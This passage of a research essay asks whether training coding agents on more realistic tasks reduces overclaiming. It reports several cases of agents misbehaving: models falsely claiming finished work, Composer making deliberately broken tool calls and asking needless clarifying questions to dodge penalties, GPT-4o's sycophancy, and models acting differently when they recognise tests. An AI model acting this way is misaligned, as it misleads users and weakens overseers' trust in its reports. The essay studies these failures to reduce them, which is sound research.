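Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases mainly to work that people still have to do, rather than to most AI-written code being useless. Suppose a release takes ten hours, three for writing code and seven for reviewing, testing and packaging it. If an agent writes the code four times as fast, the release takes 7.75 hours, so the developer can make about 29% more releases in the same time. The increase would be the same even if all the code were correct and the agent's confidence in it were justified.

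The autocomplete figures support this explanation. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code and the developer accepts or rejects it, so the tool never reports that a task is finished. Its gains still shrink on the way to a release, which means the pattern can occur without overconfident agents. Overconfidence could make the pattern worse, because reviewers have more to check when they can't trust an agent's report. The study can't test this, since it has no data on the agents' confidence and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

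The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they become busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with a paid GitHub subscription that had no AI features, and found no lasting increase in commits. In four app marketplaces, they also found that the number of new apps had generally grown, but use of new apps in their first three months had not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

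### When tests understate ability

The same mismatch can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests that come with a pull request may be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. If a model succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks but faulty tests reject 15 of its good results, it appears to succeed on 80. Training its confidence to match that 80% would leave it 15 points underconfident.

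How much faulty tests matter varies by benchmark. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. Correcting for such errors barely changed the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found many broken tasks.

METR's review also gave the models only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems, and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. A user who plans to give feedback needs to know the chance of success after revision, which could be well above the chance on the first attempt.

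Studies of real work can also understate how much AI tools help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up to a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. Newer tools seemed to speed developers up, but some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work, so METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

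## Whether training on more realistic data closes the gap

If models are overconfident in their work partly because their training tasks are tidier than real ones, an obvious remedy is to train them on more realistic data. Developers have tried at least four kinds.

| Kind of data | What makes it realistic | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Some requests fail whatever the agent does | Admitting that the task can't be done |
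| Real use | The requests and the users' reactions are genuine | Signs that the user was satisfied |
| Questions that later events settle | Nobody knows the answer at the time | A probability close to the outcome |
| Lifelike simulations | The files, tools and length of the work resemble a real job | Whatever the developer's grader looks for |

### Impossible tasks

After o3's false claims, OpenAI gave its next reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three settings in which earlier models had often misled users. Some coding tasks lacked something necessary, such as network access, or were far too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off a tool such as the web browser, or made it return errors. In the рest, it removed something essential from the request,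 such as the image that a question was about.

OpenAI compared the new model, gpt-5-thinking, with o3. It counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
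| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions the model declined | 44% | 53% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training settings, deceptive responses fell by 64% to 90%. AbstentionBench, a set of ill-posed and unanswerable questions, resembles those settings less. The share of its questions that the model wrongly tried to answer fell from 56% to 47%, a relative drop of only about 16%. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, o3 answered nearly every question and gpt-5-thinking declined about 5%. The model may therefore have learned to recognise particular obstacles more than it learned to admit ignorance in general. But the two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this training.

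OpenAI also checked conversations representative of ordinary use, using a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, which is better evidence of an improvement outside the training settings. On an internal data set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. But it can miss a false report that leaves no sign in the written reasoning, such as one by an agent that has lost track of which files it opened.

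The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had introduced this training. Smyth and colleagues report that these models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4%. These rates are high, but they don't show whether the training helped, because Smyth and colleagues didn't run o3 on the same reviews, or a copy of GPT-5.6 without the training. The training could have lowered the rate of explicit false claims substantially, though it can't have lowered the rate of misleading reports by more than 6.4 percentage points.

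The tasks also differ. Every review in OverclaimBench was feasible, so nothing prevented the agent from opening the remaining files. An agent that has learned to report a broken browser hasn't necessarily learned to report that it stopped early. Training may even reward the first admission but not the second, for example if a developer rewards "I can't do this" on impossible tasks and only complete work on feasible ones.

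Rates of deception also depend on how researchers define it. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition lowered the measured rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a figure of about 0.25% from OpenAI's system card. This is the share of real coding tasks by OpenAI employees in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would "strongly object to", such as making up research results. GPT-5.5 did so less often. The 0.25% figure is compatible with the 93.6% because it counts only serious misbehaviour and includes every task, whether or not the agent left work undone.

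New kinds of deception can also appear after developers train against the known ones. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

### Real users and their reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on its customers' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that it is much easier to simulate a user's computer than the user. The company therefore releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and checks the updated model before releasing it. One cycle takes about five hours.

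In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The first measure can catch bad code that a developer deletes without complaining to the agent. But neither measure shows whether Composer's reports about its work were true. A user who believes a false report will probably keep the code at first, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which may be before the user discovers the problem.

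Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't report how well the broken calls predicted failure. If they predicted it better than chance, Composer had some usable information about which tasks it would fail, but training had taught it to avoid the penalty instead of warning the user.

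Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, so Cursor changed the reward. An agent that asks more questions may therefore be responding to its reward rather than to an unclear request.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people use the model. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but in real use a dissatisfied user exposes the problem and the company can fix it. This is a good argument for failures that users notice. However, Tang and colleagues could identify failures only when developers objected to them, and training on complaints would likewise miss failures that nobody objects to.

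Suppose an agent skips the tests in 100 sessions, and 40 users would complain if it admitted this, but only 15 would find out and complain if it claimed to have run them. The feedback would then favour the false claim, even though every user and every task was real.

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

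Testing with real users didn't catch the problem, because the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

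OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. Sycophancy also differs from overclaiming, but a user who can't check a work report may prefer a reassuring one for much the same reason. Rewarding that preference would make such reports more common.

### Questions that later events settle

In forecasting training, a model gets only information from before a certain date and estimates the probability of a later event, such as a candidate winning an election. Once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule determines the reward from the probability and the outcome, so the reward doesn't depend on how convincing the forecast sounds.

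Two studies led by Benjamin Turtel of Lightning Rod Labs, a company that produces forecasting data, measured calibration before and after such training. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on automatically generated questions and on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. They tested it on similar questions and on questions people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

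| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.198 |

The Polymarket results after training combine seven forecasts per question, which may account for some of the improvement. Combining forecasts is unlikely to explain the Metaculus results, because combining seven from the untrained Qwen model slightly raised its ECE, to 0.229. An untrained Qwen model with seven times as many parameters still had an ECE of 0.191.

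Polymarket's prices had an ECE of 0.043 and a Brier score of 0.151. Training closed more than half of the model's calibration gap to the market, but only about 40% of the gap in Brier score. If the remaining calibration error were spread evenly, eliminating it would close only about 0.004 of the remaining 0.039 gap in Brier score. Most of the market's remaining advantage therefore probably came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

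Training on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration either. With standard GRPO and no additional safeguards, 39.3% of the Polymarket model's forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% ranges, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One response reads, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." When the researchers stopped dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation, 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.

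To see why the division matters, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| Outcome | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Advantage of 100% under standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (90% of the time) | −0.01 | 0 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (10%) | −0.81 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.09 | −0.10 | +0.8 |

On average, the honest forecast earns the higher reward. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. The 100% forecast earns the higher reward nine times out of ten, so training favours it.

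Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward more directly in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same questions with three different rewards. Each time, the model stated an answer and its confidence in that answer.

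When rewarded only for accuracy, the model was so poorly calibrated that it would have received a better calibration score by stating 0% confidence every time. RLCR's reward corrected this, but the model then answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of its responses. Adding an extra point for each right answer reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy without worsening the calibration score. This supports the earlier suspicion that RLCR does too little to encourage guesses on hard questions. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 under RLCR and 1.19 with the extra point.

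The same experiment is evidence that realistic data alone does not ensure good calibration. The questions and outcomes came from real events in all three cases, but the model was badly calibrated when its reward did not depend on confidence.

Chandak and colleagues found that training models to forecast future events also improved their calibration on SimpleQA and on two sets of academic questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. This is the most encouraging evidence that models can learn something general from real outcomes. But training only on open-ended forecasting questions didn't improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers included both kinds in the final training set.

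*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which introduced P(IK), also found partial transfer. It trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, and the predictions carried over to new kinds of question to some extent but were poorly calibrated there. None of these transfer tests had a model judge its own work on a long task or report on it.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence, which is somewhat closer to agent work. Training on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions with a Brier reward improved calibration by 30–40% and reduced the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, the model's Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the score works as in the earlier Polymarket study, answering 50% to every question would give 0.25, so neither model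 did better than that overall, despite the trained model's improved calibration.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind a forecast was good. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training rewards the highest forecast most, even if it was based on a bad argument. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such rewards can teach a model to rationalise outcomes. They also note that settled questions may have appeared in a model's pretraining data, so questions that are still open are a better test.

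### More lifelike simulations

Developers can also make the simulated environment more realistic. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the simulation must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible. He says a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to raise its reward. An agent that can tell the difference might report its work honestly in an obvious simulation and less honestly elsewhere, or the reverse. Cassano gives no measurements of how often models behave differently in environments they recognize as fake.

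Tests have the same problem. Smyth and colleagues avoided test-like wording, partly to keep models from recognising the evaluation. They note that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the rates on OverclaimBench are too low.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that safety training in one setting may not work in another. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of the paper, a model that learned to cheat in coding environments used to train production models then misbehaved more broadly. Standard RLHF safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks. This supports safety training on tasks that resemble agents' work. But the model had learned to cheat in real training environments, so realistic tasks did not protect against misbehaviour when the model could exploit the reward. The study is indirect evidence on overclaiming, because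 it concerns misbehaviour in general.

Two other results come closer to varying the realism of the task while keeping the reward fixed. In the first, Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, so they trained the same model with identical settings on different versions of the data. Its forecasts got worse after training on the original questions, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question, but improved after training on questions without these leaks. A fully filtered set improved them further with a third as many questions.

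The second concerns task length. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they could have continued. An agent that stops early has more unfinished work to disclose, so training on longer tasks might reduce overclaiming by leading agents to finish more of the work.

### Lowering confidence and finding failures

Real outcomes can teach a model how often it succeeds and which of its attempts are likely to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks and receives a Brier penalty for its stated confidence.

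| What the agent states | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0.37 |
| 35% for every task | 0.23 |
| 65% for 40 tasks, of which 26 succeed, and 15% for 60, of which 9 succeed | 0.17 |

About 70% of the total improvement comes from the first step, lowering every estimate to the average. A model can learn this step easily because it requires no knowledge of the individual tasks. The second step requires evidence that distinguishes the agent's failures from its successes.

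The agent may sometimes lack that evidence, which may be why the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study judged finished patches so poorly. Experience of failure doesn't always provide it either. In the job-offer experiment by Barkan and colleagues, failure made Claude Sonnet 3.5 more careful but no better at choosing tasks.

Forecasting training seems to have improved both calibration and discrimination. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell by 0.068. If calibration errors were spread evenly, better calibration would account for about 0.036 of this and better discrimination for the rest. This is a rough estimate, because uneven errors would change the split and the main results don't include AUROC. But the forecasting models had news articles that contained evidence about the event. An agent judging a patch may have no comparable evidence unless it can run good tests.

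### The case for realistic tasks

The best argument for realistic tasks is that a model trained only on easy ones may never learn the difference between finishing a job and claiming to have finished. Smyth and colleagues call this failure, described earlier, goal misgeneralization. If it causes overclaiming, developers need to include long, realistic tasks in training, because more practice on easy ones would not correct it.

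Smyth and colleagues' other explanation is that the grader rewards false reports. If so, more realistic tasks would make overclaiming worse, because the agent would have more to gain from a false claim. Even a grader that doesn't reward false reports now could start to if long tasks are added without improving it.

Real use also reveals failures that developers wouldn't have thought to simulate. OpenAI based its impossible tasks on problems it had seen in earlier models, and Cursor discovered Composer's broken tool calls during training on real use. A model also can't learn its success rate on a company's vague requests from clearly specified exercises alone. These are good reasons to use realistic data, but the benefits depend on someone identifying the failures and changing the reward.

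### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the studies above tests whether overclaiming changes when the training tasks are made more realistic and the reward stays the same. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work.

To settle the question, researchers would train copies of one model in four ways, varying both the realism of the tasks and the grader, as in the comparison proposed earlier. Half the copies would get short tasks with complete instructions, and half would get long tasks rebuilt from real sessions, including vague requests and some that can't be completed. Within each half, some copies would have a grader that is given only the final files and the report, and the others would have one that also checks the transcript. The scoring formula would otherwise be identical.

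The table shows what three explanations would predict, using invented rates of false or misleading reports among incomplete runs on new tasks.

| Explanation | Short tasks, report only | Realistic tasks, report only | Short tasks, transcript checked | Realistic tasks, transcript checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic tasks help by themselves | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Only the grader matters | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
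| Realistic tasks help only with a grader that checks | 50% | 60% | 45% | 20% |

The two sets of training tasks would have to be equally difficult for the starting model, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could explain any apparent effect of realism. The new tasks should be long, feasible and drawn from kinds of work absent from all four training sets, so that a model couldn't do well by recognising a familiar obstacle.

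Researchers would also need to count misleading reports across all runs, not just incomplete runs. These two counts can move in opposite directions, as they did in Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment, so using only one could make a training method seem much better or worse than it is.

After each task, the agent would estimate its chance of success, with no reward for the estimate. Comparing these estimates with hidden tests and expert review would show whether realistic training had lowered the agent's average confidence, improved its AUROC, or both. It would also show whether better estimates come with more accurate reports.

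The researchers would need nearly 400 incomplete runs in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misleading reports from 50% to 40%. They should also train several copies of the model per condition, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. AI companies could run this experiment most easily, but an outside group could start with an open-weight model that often overclaims, such as Qwen3.8-27B.
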